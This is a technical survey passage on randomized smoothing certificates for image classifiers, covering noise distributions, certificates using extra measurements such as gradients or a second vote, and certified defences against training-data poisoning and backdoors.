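For some noises, the dual bound loses very little. Laplace noise with L2 changes, for example, has no worst-case shift. If the adversary can make a change of length b to a CIFAR-10 image, either by moving one coordinate or by spreading the change evenly, the worst vote at p_A = 0.763 is 38.8%, and the dual bound gives 38.6%.

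It is much larger in the case that Saxena and colleagues plot, which comes from DP-SGD. This private training method draws a random part of the training data at each step and adds noise to the update. Each example is drawn with probability 0.00256 at each step, the noise has σ = 0.05, and the attacker adds or removes 100 examples in total. With so little noise, the worst-case update shows almost perfectly whether any of the 100 examples was drawn. The probability that none of them was drawn is 0.99744^100, or 77.4%.

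If the attacker removes 100 examples, the clean distribution loses 22.6% of its probability and the rest is scaled up to total 1, so A's vote can fall to (p_A − 0.226)/0.774. If the attacker adds 100 examples, the clean outcomes keep 77.4% of their probability and new outcomes take the rest, so A's vote can fall to 0.774·p_A. A mixture of additions and removals does less damage when the vote is close to the limit.

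With two classes, a prediction from a single step is safe if p_A is above 0.646. A single profile for all 100 changes guarantees only p_A − 0.226, so p_A must be above 0.726. Splitting the threat model into combinations of additions and removals brings the threshold back down to 0.646, but the certifier must then check 101 combinations instead of one profile.

### Does the hockey-stick theorem need the same condition?

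The theorem that hockey-stick limits recover the exact bound also takes a maximum over all shifted distributions at each order, and different distributions may attain the maximum at different orders. As Rose and Oprea restate it, a prediction is certified against a set of shifted distributions if and only if it is certified against every distribution within two hockey-stick limits, where each limit is the largest divergence in the set at that order.

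The two-option example contradicts the "only if" half. With two classes, both of the theorem's orders are 1.4, and Q₁ and Q₂ each have a hockey-stick divergence of 0.3 at that order. The distribution that multiplies the clean density by 0.49/0.85 where the classifier returns A and by 0.51/0.15 where it returns B has a divergence of 0.51 − 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.3, so it is also within the limit, but B wins under it by 0.51 to 0.49. The hockey-stick limits therefore do not certify the prediction, even though it is safe against Q₁ and Q₂.

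Adding more orders does not help, because this distribution stays within the limit at every order. The same example therefore applies to Yang and colleagues' remark that the f-divergence method becomes tight with all hockey-stick divergences, though they consider using them all infeasible in practice.

The "if" half always holds. The full equivalence holds when the threat model has a worst-case shift, and also for any single shifted distribution. A certifier without a worst-case shift can therefore still reach the exact bound by applying the theorem to each shifted distribution separately, if there are few enough of them. But one of the NeurIPS reviewers noted that the maximisation over δ is intractable in general.

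## New noise distributions for L1, L2 and L-infinity changes

But for some noise distributions, a proof identifies the worst change in advance. Zhang and colleagues designed several such distributions, hoping to certify more than Gaussian or Laplace noise can. They started from the two terms of their dual bound. The accuracy term, λp_A, grows with the vote for A, and the robustness term falls with a larger discrepancy (the integral of the positive part of λp − q). Wider noise raises the robustness term but usually lowers the accuracy term.

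### The thin shell

Gaussian noise has its highest density at zero, yet in thousands of dimensions it almost never comes close to zero. The surface of a sphere of radius ρ grows like ρ^(d−1), so the length of the noise has a density proportional to

ρ^(d−1) · exp(−ρ²/(2σ²)).

The density of a Gaussian noise vector's L2 length peaks at σ√(d−1), or roughly σ√d, with a spread of about 0.7σ in any high dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), nearly all noise vectors have a length within 2σ of 55.4σ. Laplace noise behaves the same way under the L1 norm.

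Zhang and colleagues regard this as a defect, because they want the noise to stay near the original image. Lowering σ moves the shell inward but also makes it thinner, which they expected to reduce robustness. Their remedy is to multiply the density by ‖z‖^(−k), which cancels k of the d − 1 powers of ρ:

- for L1 changes, ‖z‖₁^(−k) · exp(−‖z‖₁/b)
- for L2 changes, ‖z‖₂^(−k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²))
- for L-infinity changes, ‖z‖_∞^(−k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²))

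Setting k = 0 gives Laplace or Gaussian noise. In the L2 family, the noise has the same length distribution as Gaussian noise in d − k dimensions. With d = 100 and σ = 1, raising k from 0 to 50 lowers the most likely length from 9.9 to 7.0 and leaves the spread of lengths almost unchanged. Lowering σ instead to reach the same most likely length would reduce the spread by 30%.

The L-infinity family mixes two norms because spherical noise works poorly against L-infinity changes. With spherical noise, such as Gaussian noise, certifying an L-infinity radius of r requires an L2 radius of r√d, because the attacker can move every coordinate by r. A limit of 8/255, or eight brightness levels, requires an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet (d = 150,528). The factor ‖z‖_∞^(−k) favours noise that is spread evenly over the pixels, which points towards the corners of the L-infinity ball,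 where the worst changes lie.

Using the L-infinity norm in both factors works much worse, although it looks more natural. That noise lies in a thin shell around a cube, and moving every coordinate by r pushes most of it out of the shell. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for noise of a reasonable size, the discrepancy approaches its maximum, λ, as the dimension grows. The certificate therefore fails unless the vote is almost unanimous.

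### Computing the certificate

For all three families, Zhang and colleagues prove that the discrepancy at every λ is maximised by the change [r, 0, …, 0] for L1 and L2 limits and by [r, r, …, r] for L-infinity limits. Since the same change is worst for every λ, the dual bound is exact.

The proof for L2 and L-infinity changes uses reflection. Suppose the attack moves the first coordinate by δ₁ > 0. Take a point z with z₁ > δ₁ where λp is at least q, and reflect it across the plane z₁ = δ₁. The mirror image is as far from the shifted centre as z, so q has the same value there. It is no further from the clean centre than z, so p is at least as large and λp is still at least q. Pairing points this way shows that the discrepancy never falls as δ₁ grows, and the same holds for the other coordinates. For L1 changes, a second reflection shows that moving part of the perturbation from one coordinate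 to another where it is already larger never lowers the discrepancy.

There is no closed formula for the resulting bound, so the certifier estimates the discrepancy by sampling. Written as an average over clean noise, it is

D = E_P[ max(λ − q/p, 0) ].

To test a radius r, the certifier

1. estimates p_A and D on a small batch for a grid of values of λ, and keeps the λ with the best bound;
2. draws fresh noise, and computes a lower confidence bound on p_A and a new estimate of D at that λ;
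3. certifies r if λp_A − D, minus an allowance for sampling error in D, is above one half.

Every term in the average lies between 0 and λ, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of ±λ·√(log(2/α)/(2n)) around the estimate, with failure probability α.

This allowance is proportional to λ, so it has the same effect as lowering p_A, by 0.6 percentage points with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, that would reduce the radius from 1.28 to 1.25. The loss is larger for confident votes, and a unanimous vote would give a radius of at most 2.50σ, compared with 3.81σ from the closed formula. More samples would remove most of the loss with little extra compute, because estimating D doesn't require running the network.

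### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues used published networks, ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, instead of training their own. They compared the new noise with Laplace noise for L1 changes and with Gaussian noise for L2 and L-infinity changes. For L-infinity changes they used networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. Each figure below is the certified accuracy of the best network at that radius.

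| Dataset and change | Radius | Laplace or Gaussian noise | New noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 1.0 | 30% | 34% |
| ImageNet, L1 | 1.0 | 41% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 43% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.0 | 10% | 11% |
| ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | 37% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 2/255 | 58% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 25% | 32% |

The new noise scored higher at every radius they list. On ImageNet, they obtained no useful L-infinity result with either noise. Their own L2 figures for Gaussian noise convert, by the √d conversion, to 29% at an L-infinity radius of about 1/255 and 12% at about 2/255.

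For L2 changes, they set k to 500 on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet. For L-infinity changes, they set it to 250. They also raised σ so that the noise had the same typical length as the Gaussian noise (standard deviation σ₀) on which the network had been trained. This largely undoes the original idea, because the shell stays where it was and only becomes thicker, by 9% on CIFAR-10 with k = 500.

### Where the gain could come from

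The thicker shell hardly helps certification. As in the one-coordinate case, a base classifier can return B at every point beyond the p_A quantile of the noise along the attack direction, so no valid certificate based on the vote can have a radius larger than that quantile. With k = 500, the noise along any one direction is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀, and its p_A quantile differs from the Gaussian one by less than 0.1%.

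The same argument limits the other two families at the settings in these experiments. In the L1 family, a single coordinate follows the original Laplace distribution almost exactly. For the mixed noise, the attack is along the diagonal, where the sum of thousands of independent signs is approximately Gaussian. A small change hardly alters the length of a noise vector, so robustness depends on the spread along the attack direction and very little on the thickness of the shell.

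Any real gain must therefore come from higher votes. The total variation distance between the L2 noise with k = 500 and the original Gaussian noise is 0.043, so no vote can differ by more than 4.3 percentage points. The mixed noise differs more from Gaussian noise, and on CIFAR-10 it lowers the typical largest noise on any pixel value from about 3.7σ₀ to 2.6σ₀, which may make the images easier for a network to classify. But Gaussian noise certifies 31% at 6/255, so to reach 32% at 8/255, the votes would have to rise enough to increase the typical radius by about a third. Zhang and colleagues report only certified accuracy, which does not show whether the votes rose that much.

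Yang and colleagues tested noise from the same L2 family and found that it did not outperform Gaussian noise. The first version of their paper says that it matched Gaussian noise only after they tuned the exponent. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper pointed out that this conflicts with the paper's results, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that different parameter choices might explain the difference. Given the quantile argument, Yang and colleagues' result is more believable.

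Another reviewer asked whether they had picked the best k for each radius, which would guarantee at least a tie with the baseline, k = 0. They used one k per dataset for all L2 radii, but the choice affects the result. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy with k = 100 is 43%, no better than the baseline. It is 46% with k = 500 and 41% with k = 2,000. If they chose k = 500 from these same figures, the comparison favours the new noise.

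A third reviewer doubted that gains of one percentage point were significant. Zhang and colleagues replied that the increase from 49% to 50% on ImageNet has a p-value of 0.0016. That value corresponds to 50,000 images per method, the whole validation set; with 500 images, it would be 0.75. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image, and at that rate certifying 50,000 images would take two months per network.

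### Stronger baselines

For L1 changes, uniform noise does better than either noise in the table. At an ImageNet radius of 1.0, Yang and colleagues certified 49% of images with uniform noise and 55% after adding stability training. Zhang and colleagues, who certified 42%, accepted that these results were better. Differences in training can also matter more than the new factor. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, Yang and colleagues certified 39% with ordinary Laplace noise, five points more than Zhang and colleagues did with their new noise.

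Much of the advantage of uniform noise comes from training too. In the first version, Yang and colleagues compared uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise of equal variance on several architectures. A fully connected network learned equally well with all three, but convolutional networks reached much higher accuracy with uniform noise. Rotating the noise vectors by a fixed random-looking matrix removed this difference, so the advantage depends on how the noise lines up with the pixels, which a formula for the radius cannot predict.

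For L-infinity changes, a reviewer called interval bound propagation the stronger baseline. This method passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer and trains the network to keep the final ranges narrow. The reviewer put its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 32% for a radius of 8/255, which matches the best result with the mixed noise. The reviewer also cited a smoothing result of about 63% at 2/255, above Zhang and colleagues' 60%.

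Zhang and colleagues answered that interval bound propagation needs a particular model structure, while smoothing works with any model. They also applied their noise to the network behind the 2/255 result and reported 64.7%, up from 62.6%. This is a fairer comparison than one between different networks. The published table still compares the new noise only with Gaussian noise.

### Later work on the shape of the noise

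In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first changed the exponent in the Gaussian density from 2 to other values, keeping the average squared length of the noise fixed. They derived practically the same certified radius for every exponent in high dimensions. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.0 was 37.9% with exponent 1 and 38.0% with exponents 2, 4 and 8.

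They then tested densities with the factor ‖z‖^(−k), using far more extreme values than Zhang and colleagues: k = 3,060 on CIFAR-10 and 150,520 on ImageNet. With k so close to d, the length of the noise varies widely and the shell is no longer thin. The results were worse than with Gaussian noise, even though the networks had been trained on the ‖z‖^(−k) noise. At an L2 radius of 1.5, certified accuracy was 11.5% against 12.7% on CIFAR-10 and 23.3% against 26.9% on ImageNet. Raising the exponent to 8 recovered part of the loss, and Shu and colleagues concluded that Gaussian noise is probably the ceiling for this family. (These figures come from a certificate that also uses votes under a second noise distribution, but they report a similar effect without it.)

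In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) keep the established noise densities but give each pixel its own noise level, which a neural network can choose. If σ_i is the scale for pixel i, the guarantee covers every change δ for which the vector of ratios δ_i/σ_i has norm at most R, the radius for equal noise. This allows larger changes to noisier pixels. The ordinary Lp radius is only R times the smallest σ_i, so it improves only if the votes rise enough to compensate. Hong and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. This result supports adapting the noise to the data but gives no reason to prefer a new density.

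Gaussian noise remains a standard choice for images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as the well-known scheme and refers readers to Yang and colleagues' method for other noise distributions.

### The 1/√d limit

For L-infinity changes, the quantile argument applies well beyond the mixed noise. Suppose that flipping the sign of any coordinate leaves the noise density unchanged, that the noise has a typical length of σ√d, and that no few coordinates dominate it. Then no certificate based on the vote can exceed about

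σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √d,

which is the Gaussian radius. With p_A = 0.99, certifying 8/255 takes σ = 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 5.2 on ImageNet, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. No network could recognise an image under noise five times as large as the whole brightness range.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proved upper limits on the certifiable radius for independent noise on each coordinate, with tighter ones for generalised Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues proved a limit for every noise distribution. They make two demands on the noise:

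- Robustness: a vote slightly above one half, at ½ + s, must certify some radius ε.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at least distance 1 apart, some base classifier's vote must differ between them by at least ℓ.

The accuracy condition is very weak. In the L-infinity norm, distance 1 can mean changing a pixel from black to white, and the condition requires only that some classifier can tell the two images apart. Without it, a defender could use enormous noise and certify a classifier that gives almost the same answer everywhere. Yang and colleagues prove that if s/ℓ is below a fixed constant, ε in the L-infinity norm is at most a constant times 1/√d. For general Lp norms with p above 2, the limit shrinks like d^(1/p − 1/2). Gaussian noise achieves these rates, so other noise can improve the radius only by a constant factor.

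A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper inferred that its L-infinity gain must be small. Zhang and colleagues replied that constants matter in practice. A factor of 1.3 would indeed be worth having, but the quantile argument rules out even a gain of that size for their noise at an equal vote and length.

The theorem does not rule out gains from better training, because higher votes give larger radii at the same σ. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggested getting around the limit with noise whose distribution changes with the input, but the final theorem covers that case too. They also suggest exploiting the structure of problems with many classes, though current certificates treat the top two classes separately and so do not benefit from that structure.

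The other is to collect more information about the base classifier than its vote under one noise distribution. Shu and colleagues show that if the classifier is always correct for noise below a certain length, votes under a second, truncated noise distribution can certify an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. Dividing by √d gives an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ in any sufficiently high dimension. Real networks only partly satisfy the assumption about correctness.

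## Adding further facts about the base classifier

The exact bound is the best possible only if the certifier uses no information about the base classifier beyond its vote. One more fact about the base classifier can often rule out the half-space classifier that attains the bound.

Most extra measurements fit one scheme. Let h(z) again be the probability that the base classifier returns A on the noisy input z. Each measurement fixes an integral ∫ g_i·h = m_i, where the certifier knows the weight function g_i. For the ordinary vote, g₁ = p and m₁ = p_A. The worst case is then

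minimise ∫ q·h over all h between 0 and 1
subject to ∫ g_i·h = m_i for every measurement i.

With one multiplier λ_i per measurement, the solution returns A wherever

q(z) < λ₁g₁(z) + λ₂g₂(z) + …

This is the generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Chernoff and Scheffé proved in 1952. A further measurement can only remove candidates from the search, so A's lowest vote rises or stays the same. This holds when the measurements are exact, but in practice each one also uses up samples.

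### An example on the number line

Suppose the input is 0, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns A within 1.645 of the input and B everywhere else. The vote for A is 0.9, which alone certifies a radius of 1.282, but the smoothed prediction stays A for every shift up to 1.644. The vote alone can't certify more because a classifier that returns A everywhere below 1.282 has the same vote, and its smoothed prediction changes just past a shift of 1.282.

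Now measure how fast the vote changes as the input moves. By symmetry, this slope is zero for the real classifier. For the half-line it is −0.175, so the half-line drops out. The weight function for the slope is z·p(z), so the worst classifier returns A where

e^(rz − r²/2) < λ₁ + λ₂z.

An exponential curve lies below a straight line on at most one interval. Only the real classifier's interval gives both a vote of 0.9 and a slope of zero, so the certified radius rises to 1.644.

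A second vote that discards all noise values beyond ±1.5 also helps. In this vote, the real classifier returns A every time, but the half-line classifier does so only 96.2% of the time. The worst classifier that fits both votes returns A on all of [−1.5, 1.5], which accounts for 0.866 of the original vote. The remaining 0.034 lies below −1.83, where the attack removes almost all of it. The certified radius is 1.498.

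The radius depends on the cut-off. At ±1.2, the half-line would also return A every time, so the radius stays at 1.282. At ±1.645, only the real classifier is consistent with both votes, and the radius is 1.644. At ±1.8, the radius falls to 1.520.

### The gradient of the vote

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, apply the slope measurement to images with Gaussian noise. The slope becomes a gradient ∇, with one entry per coordinate, and the second constraint is

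E_P[ h(z)·(z − x) ] = σ²∇.

For L2 changes, the worst attack runs directly against the gradient, and the worst classifier returns A between two parallel planes. If the planes lie at w₁σ and w₂σ along the attack direction, the radius is σr, where r solves

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A,
φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖∇‖,
Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = ½,

and φ is the standard normal density. (The published version has the two terms of the middle equation the other way round, which would give a false radius of 2.05 in the second case below.) At p_A = 0.9 and σ = 1, the gradient's length lies between 0 and 0.175. The radius is 1.644 at length 0, 1.404 at 0.1 and 1.282 at 0.175.

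The noise alone sets the upper limit on the gradient. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, points out that Φ⁻¹ of the vote changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base model. The one-vote certificate assumes that the vote falls at this maximum rate all the way. If the gradient is below the maximum, the vote initially falls more slowly than the certificate assumes.

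A gradient of the maximum possible size helps certify against attacks in norms other than L2, because the base classifier must then be a half-space whose orientation is known. Suppose such a gradient is spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing one coordinate then moves the image toward the boundary by only 1/55 of the change, so the L1 radius is 71σ instead of 1.282σ. When the gradient's size is between zero and the maximum, the boundary of the worst-case classifier is a curve of the form c₀ + c₁u + c₂e^(ru), where u is the position along the attack direction.

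The gradient requires no new kind of query, since it is an average of noise vectors weighted by the labels they produced. But estimating every entry takes a number of samples proportional to the dimension d. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The L2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which they estimate by taking the inner product of the averages from two independent batches. The errors of the batches are independent, so they cancel on average, and the number of samples grows only with √d.

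The L1 certificate also needs the gradient's largest entry, which likewise takes few samples to estimate. For L-infinity changes, the certifier needs the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and estimating that still takes a number of samples proportional to d. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore mostly divide the L2 radius by √d instead.

They tested the certificate on the networks of Cohen and colleagues, with 200,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. The L2 radii barely improved, so the upper bounds on the gradient must have been close to the maximum. The gains were much larger for L1 changes and for L2 changes to the red channel only. Even so, uniform noise remained better for L1 changes alone. For L-infinity changes, 4 million copies per image gave a small gain on CIFAR-10.

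Their most far-reaching result is that, under Gaussian noise, a certifier given all the vote's derivatives at one point could compute the true safe region for predictions with more than half the vote. This is possible because the vote is an analytic function of the input, so its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. The 1/√d limit for L-infinity changes therefore applies to certificates that use only the vote, not to smoothing itself. The result remains theoretical because nobody has a practical way to measure the higher derivatives of an image classifier.

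### A vote under a second noise distribution

In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) found a simple test for looseness in the one-vote certificate when the noise is drawn uniformly from an L2 ball. If the vote for A rises when the ball grows, the bound cannot be exact at that input. When they enlarged the ball's radius by 0.05 on three CIFAR-10 networks, the vote rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

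They also proved that votes under enough different noise distributions approximate the true worst vote as closely as one likes. The number of distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, use just one extra distribution, P′, and solve

minimise E_Q[h]
subject to E_P[h] = p_A and E_P′[h] = p′_A,

where p′_A is the vote for A under P′. The smoothed classifier still uses only P, so the extra votes do not affect its accuracy.

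The worst classifier returns A where q < λ₁p + λ₂p′. In the ImageNet experiments, P′ is P restricted to noise vectors of length at most T, so p′ is a fixed multiple of p inside the ball of radius T and zero outside it. The worst classifier therefore has one threshold for q/p inside the ball and another outside.

Two binary searches are then enough to find the two multipliers, because the second vote determines the inner threshold and the votes left over from outside the ball determine the outer one. Each search step needs only a one-dimensional integral because the noise is spherical.

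Sampling error is harder to handle with two votes than with one. A lower p_A is always worse for the defender, but a lower p′_A is not always worse. In the number-line example, the worst value of the second vote is the half-line's 96.2%, and any higher or lower value gives a larger radius. The certifier therefore has to search a rectangle of possible pairs (p_A, p′_A). Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that A's lowest vote is a convex function of the pair and that its minimum lies on the rectangle's edge, where they can find it quickly.

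They split the usual budget in half, giving each vote 50,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.0005. The table gives certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 2.0. "Consistency" is a training method that penalises differing predictions on noisy copies of an image.

| Dataset and training | One vote | Two votes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise only | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| MNIST, consistency | 35.6% | 41.9% |
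| CIFAR-10, noise only | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| ImageNet, noise only | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 19.1% | 22.6% |

Both columns use the same total number of samples, so the samples given to the second vote help more than they would have in the first. But both columns use the ‖z‖^(−k) noise with k close to d, which certifies less than Gaussian noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that plain Gaussian noise with strong training and one vote does about as well as their method, or slightly better.

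When Shu and colleagues raised the exponent in this noise density to 8, certified accuracy under double sampling on ImageNet rose from 18.8% to 20.7% at radius 2.0 and from 2.2% to 8.6% at radius 3.25. Double sampling with plain Gaussian noise was still higher at both radii, at 21.5% and 10.1%.

### Why the radius can grow with the dimension

Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced the guarantee of 0.02σ√d for base classifiers that make no errors on noise shorter than about σ√d. This is 1.1σ in CIFAR-10's dimension and 7.8σ in ImageNet's. Certifying against L-infinity changes of eight brightness levels then requires σ = 1.6 in any sufficiently high dimension, compared with σ = 5.2 on ImageNet for a certificate based on a single vote share of 0.99.

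The radius grows because, in high dimensions, a noise vector is almost perpendicular to the attack. An attack of length r therefore increases the noise vector's squared length from ℓ² to about ℓ² + r². The smoothed classifier keeps returning A as long as more than half of the shifted vectors stay inside the ball, whose squared radius is about σ²d.

Noise with the factor ‖z‖^(−k) makes this possible when k is close to d, because its squared length has a skewed distribution whose median is below its average of σ²d. In the ImageNet setting, the median is 8% lower, which would allow a radius of about 0.29σ√d. The constant 0.02 is conservative because it has to hold for a whole range of k. With Gaussian noise, the median and average are nearly equal, so there is little to gain this way, and Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that no certificate using Gaussian noise can reach any fixed multiple of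 √d.

The growth also depends on knowing that the second vote is exactly 1, and sampling cannot establish that. After 50,000 unanimous samples, the true vote could still be 0.99985. The classifier might make its few errors in a distant half-space, and a shift of a few σ in that direction would put half of the noise inside it, whatever the dimension. With a fixed number of samples, the certified radius therefore stops growing. Simulations by Li, Zhang and colleagues show this flattening, though double sampling still certifies a larger radius than the one-vote bound, and the gap widens with more samples.

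### Decision trees

If the base classifier is small enough, the certifier can use all of it. Lee and colleagues do this for decision trees with binary features and labels, where each feature appears at most once in the tree. The noise keeps each feature with probability a and flips it otherwise. The search over base classifiers now has a single candidate, the tree itself, and the problem is to

minimise E_Q[h] over all changes to at most r features, with h fixed.

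At each node, the vote is a times the vote of the branch the input follows plus 1 − a times the vote of the other branch. Working up from the leaves gives p_A exactly, without sampling. Changing the feature at a node swaps the two weights.

The left and right subtrees share no features, so the certifier can find the worst attack by dynamic programming. For each node and each number of changes up to r, it stores the lowest vote an attacker can reach. To compute this value, it tries every way of dividing the changes between the two subtrees, with and without using one on the node itself.

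For example, take a tree with five features and a = ¾. If feature 1 is on, the tree returns A when feature 2 or 3 is on. If feature 1 is off, it returns A when feature 4 or 5 is on. For an input with all features on, the vote is 0.9375. The vote alone is enough to certify only one change, because two changes could reduce it to 0.4375 for some classifier. For this tree, the worst two changes reduce the vote to 0.563, the worst three to 0.531 and the worst four to 0.4375, so the certified radius is three. Switching off features 2 and 3 affects only one branch, and the noise still sends a quarter of the copies down the other.

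Lee and colleagues measured the same effect on Bace, a dataset that describes molecules by 1,024 binary features. The lowest vote from the tree calculation exceeded the black-box bound by an average of 0.358 for one changed feature and 0.402 for two. Gaps of that size can easily determine whether a prediction passes one half.

The three methods cover the following cases.

| Extra knowledge | Noise | Changes |
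|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the vote (Mohapatra and colleagues) | Gaussian | L1, L2, L-infinity, or any of these within a subspace such as one colour channel |
| Second vote (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | Gaussian, with or without the factor ‖z‖^(−k) | L2; L-infinity by dividing by √d; an extension covers L1 |
| The whole tree (Lee and colleagues) | Random flips of binary features | L0 |

### Smoothness and symmetry

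Some facts come from the network's design and can be used without extra votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the network's score for A changes by at most L per unit of distance. The smoothed classifier averages these scores, and p_A is now the average. Under this assumption, the worst classifier's score for A falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L, instead of jumping from 1 to 0.

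With two classes, the exact radius under this assumption is the p_A quantile of the sum of the Gaussian noise and an independent uniform variable of width 1/L. For L = 4, σ = 0.12 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.180, compared with 0.154 without the assumption. At σ = 0.5, the same L increases the radius by only 1%.

A valid L is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives 9.7 billion for a ResNet-110 trained with noise at σ = 0.5, which is too large to be useful. Searching for the steepest nearby change gives 19, but the search can miss a steeper one, so 19 is not a proven bound. Delattre and colleagues use such local estimates on CIFAR-10 and present the resulting radii as approximations. Their results are closer to the network's accuracy under actual attacks, which suggests that ignoring smoothness explains part of the gap. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small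 L, the layer product is 6, which would guarantee a gain of about 8% at σ = 0.12 and p_A = 0.9.

Symmetry is easier to guarantee, because a designer can build it into the network. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, study point-cloud classifiers whose predictions don't change when the whole cloud is shifted or rotated. If the base classifier is invariant to shifts, an attacker gains nothing by moving all the points together, so the certifier can subtract the average movement from the attack and compare the remainder with the usual radius. Their second certificate restricts the search for a worst-case classifier to those with the same symmetry. It can be much stronger, but the subtraction comes close when the noise is small.

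### Sharing the failure probability

Every extra estimate needs a share of the allowed failure probability, as separate bounds on p_A and p_B already do. Delattre and colleagues show that giving half to each bound is wrong if the same samples also determine which class is the runner-up. The safe rule is to bound every class and divide the allowed failure probability by the number of classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a total of 0.001 leaves one in a million for each.

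Their remedy is to use a first batch of 100 copies to sort the classes into a few groups, usually three to five. With 10,000 further copies, the upper bound for a group with no votes is 0.08%, compared with 0.14% for a single class under the safe rule. The network processes no more images than before.

However, commonly used certificates have changed little. In late 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* still treated the certificate as a function of p_A alone.

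## Poisoned training data and backdoors

The certificates so far protect one input to a trained model, but an attacker may also be able to alter the training data. In a poisoning attack, they change some training examples so that the model learns something wrong. In a backdoor attack, the changed examples teach the model to return a chosen label whenever a small trigger pattern appears, and the attacker later adds that pattern to a test image.

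Randomized smoothing can handle both attacks if it treats the training set and the test image together as the input. The base classifier is then the whole process of training a model and running it on the test image. The defender randomises the training set thousands of times, trains one model on each version and returns the most common prediction.

The exact bound is hard to compute here because the noise has several layers. Rose and Oprea's defence uses bagging, drawing k examples for each model with replacement from the n in the training set. It then adds noise to the features and, if needed, to the labels and the test image. The result is a mixture of n^k components, one for each possible list of drawn examples, which is too many to sum over.

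### Four limits on the attacker

Four numbers describe the attacker:

- m, the number of training examples they can change
- ε_f, how far they can move the features of each one
- ε_l, how far they can change each label (0 forbids changes, 1 allows any label)
- ε_te, how far they can move the test input

The attacker cannot add or delete examples. Raising one limit usually lowers the maximum allowed for the others, so the certificate describes a region of combinations instead of a single radius.

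Earlier defences cover parts of this problem. In 2021, Jia and colleagues used bagging without noise, and their certificate assumes that one poisoned example ruins any model trained on a bag containing it. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without bagging, so it trains every model on all the poisoned examples. BagFlip, from 2022, combines bagging with random replacement of discrete values. For L1, L2 or L-infinity limits, it certifies no more than bagging does, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly and stay within the limit.

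### Grouping bags by their poisoned examples

Rose and Oprea start from the convex program over f-divergence limits, so they only need an upper bound on the divergence between the clean mixture P and the attacked mixture Q. Suppose the training algorithm also received the list U of drawn examples. The attack does not affect how likely each list is, so the divergence between the two situations would be the average, over all lists, of the divergence between the matching components P_U and Q_U. Throwing the list away is a form of data processing and cannot increase the divergence. Therefore

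D_f(Q‖P) ≤ Σ_U n^(−k) · D_f(Q_U‖P_U).

This sum still has n^k terms, but most of them are equal. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a component's divergence depends only on the total L2 distance the attack moves it. If s of the k draws are poisoned examples, that distance is at most ε_f·√s. Grouping the lists by s leaves k + 1 terms:

D_f(Q‖P) ≤ Σ_s Pr(s) · δ_f( ε_f·√s / σ ).

Here s follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n, and δ_f(r) is the divergence between two Gaussians r standard deviations apart.

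Rose and Oprea used n = 60,000, k = 100 and σ = 0.5 for MNIST. The table shows the calculation of the total variation bound with these settings for m = 462, when the attacker moves each poisoned image by an L2 distance of 1.

| Poisoned draws in the bag | Share of bags | Total variation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 35.8% | 0.683 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 0.843 | 0.116 |
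| 3 | 3.5% | 0.917 | 0.032 |
| 4 or more | 0.8% | above 0.95 | 0.007 |

An attack must shift 0.4 of the probability to bring a two-class vote of 90% down to a tie, and the contributions add up to just under that. The certificate therefore covers 462 poisoned images, and one more would push the sum past 0.4. No other hockey-stick order gives a better certificate at this vote. Only 7% of the clean probability has a likelihood ratio above 1, and another 46%, from the bags without poison, has a ratio of exactly 1. The Neyman–Pearson threshold for a 10% vote therefore falls at 1, the order that corresponds to total variation.

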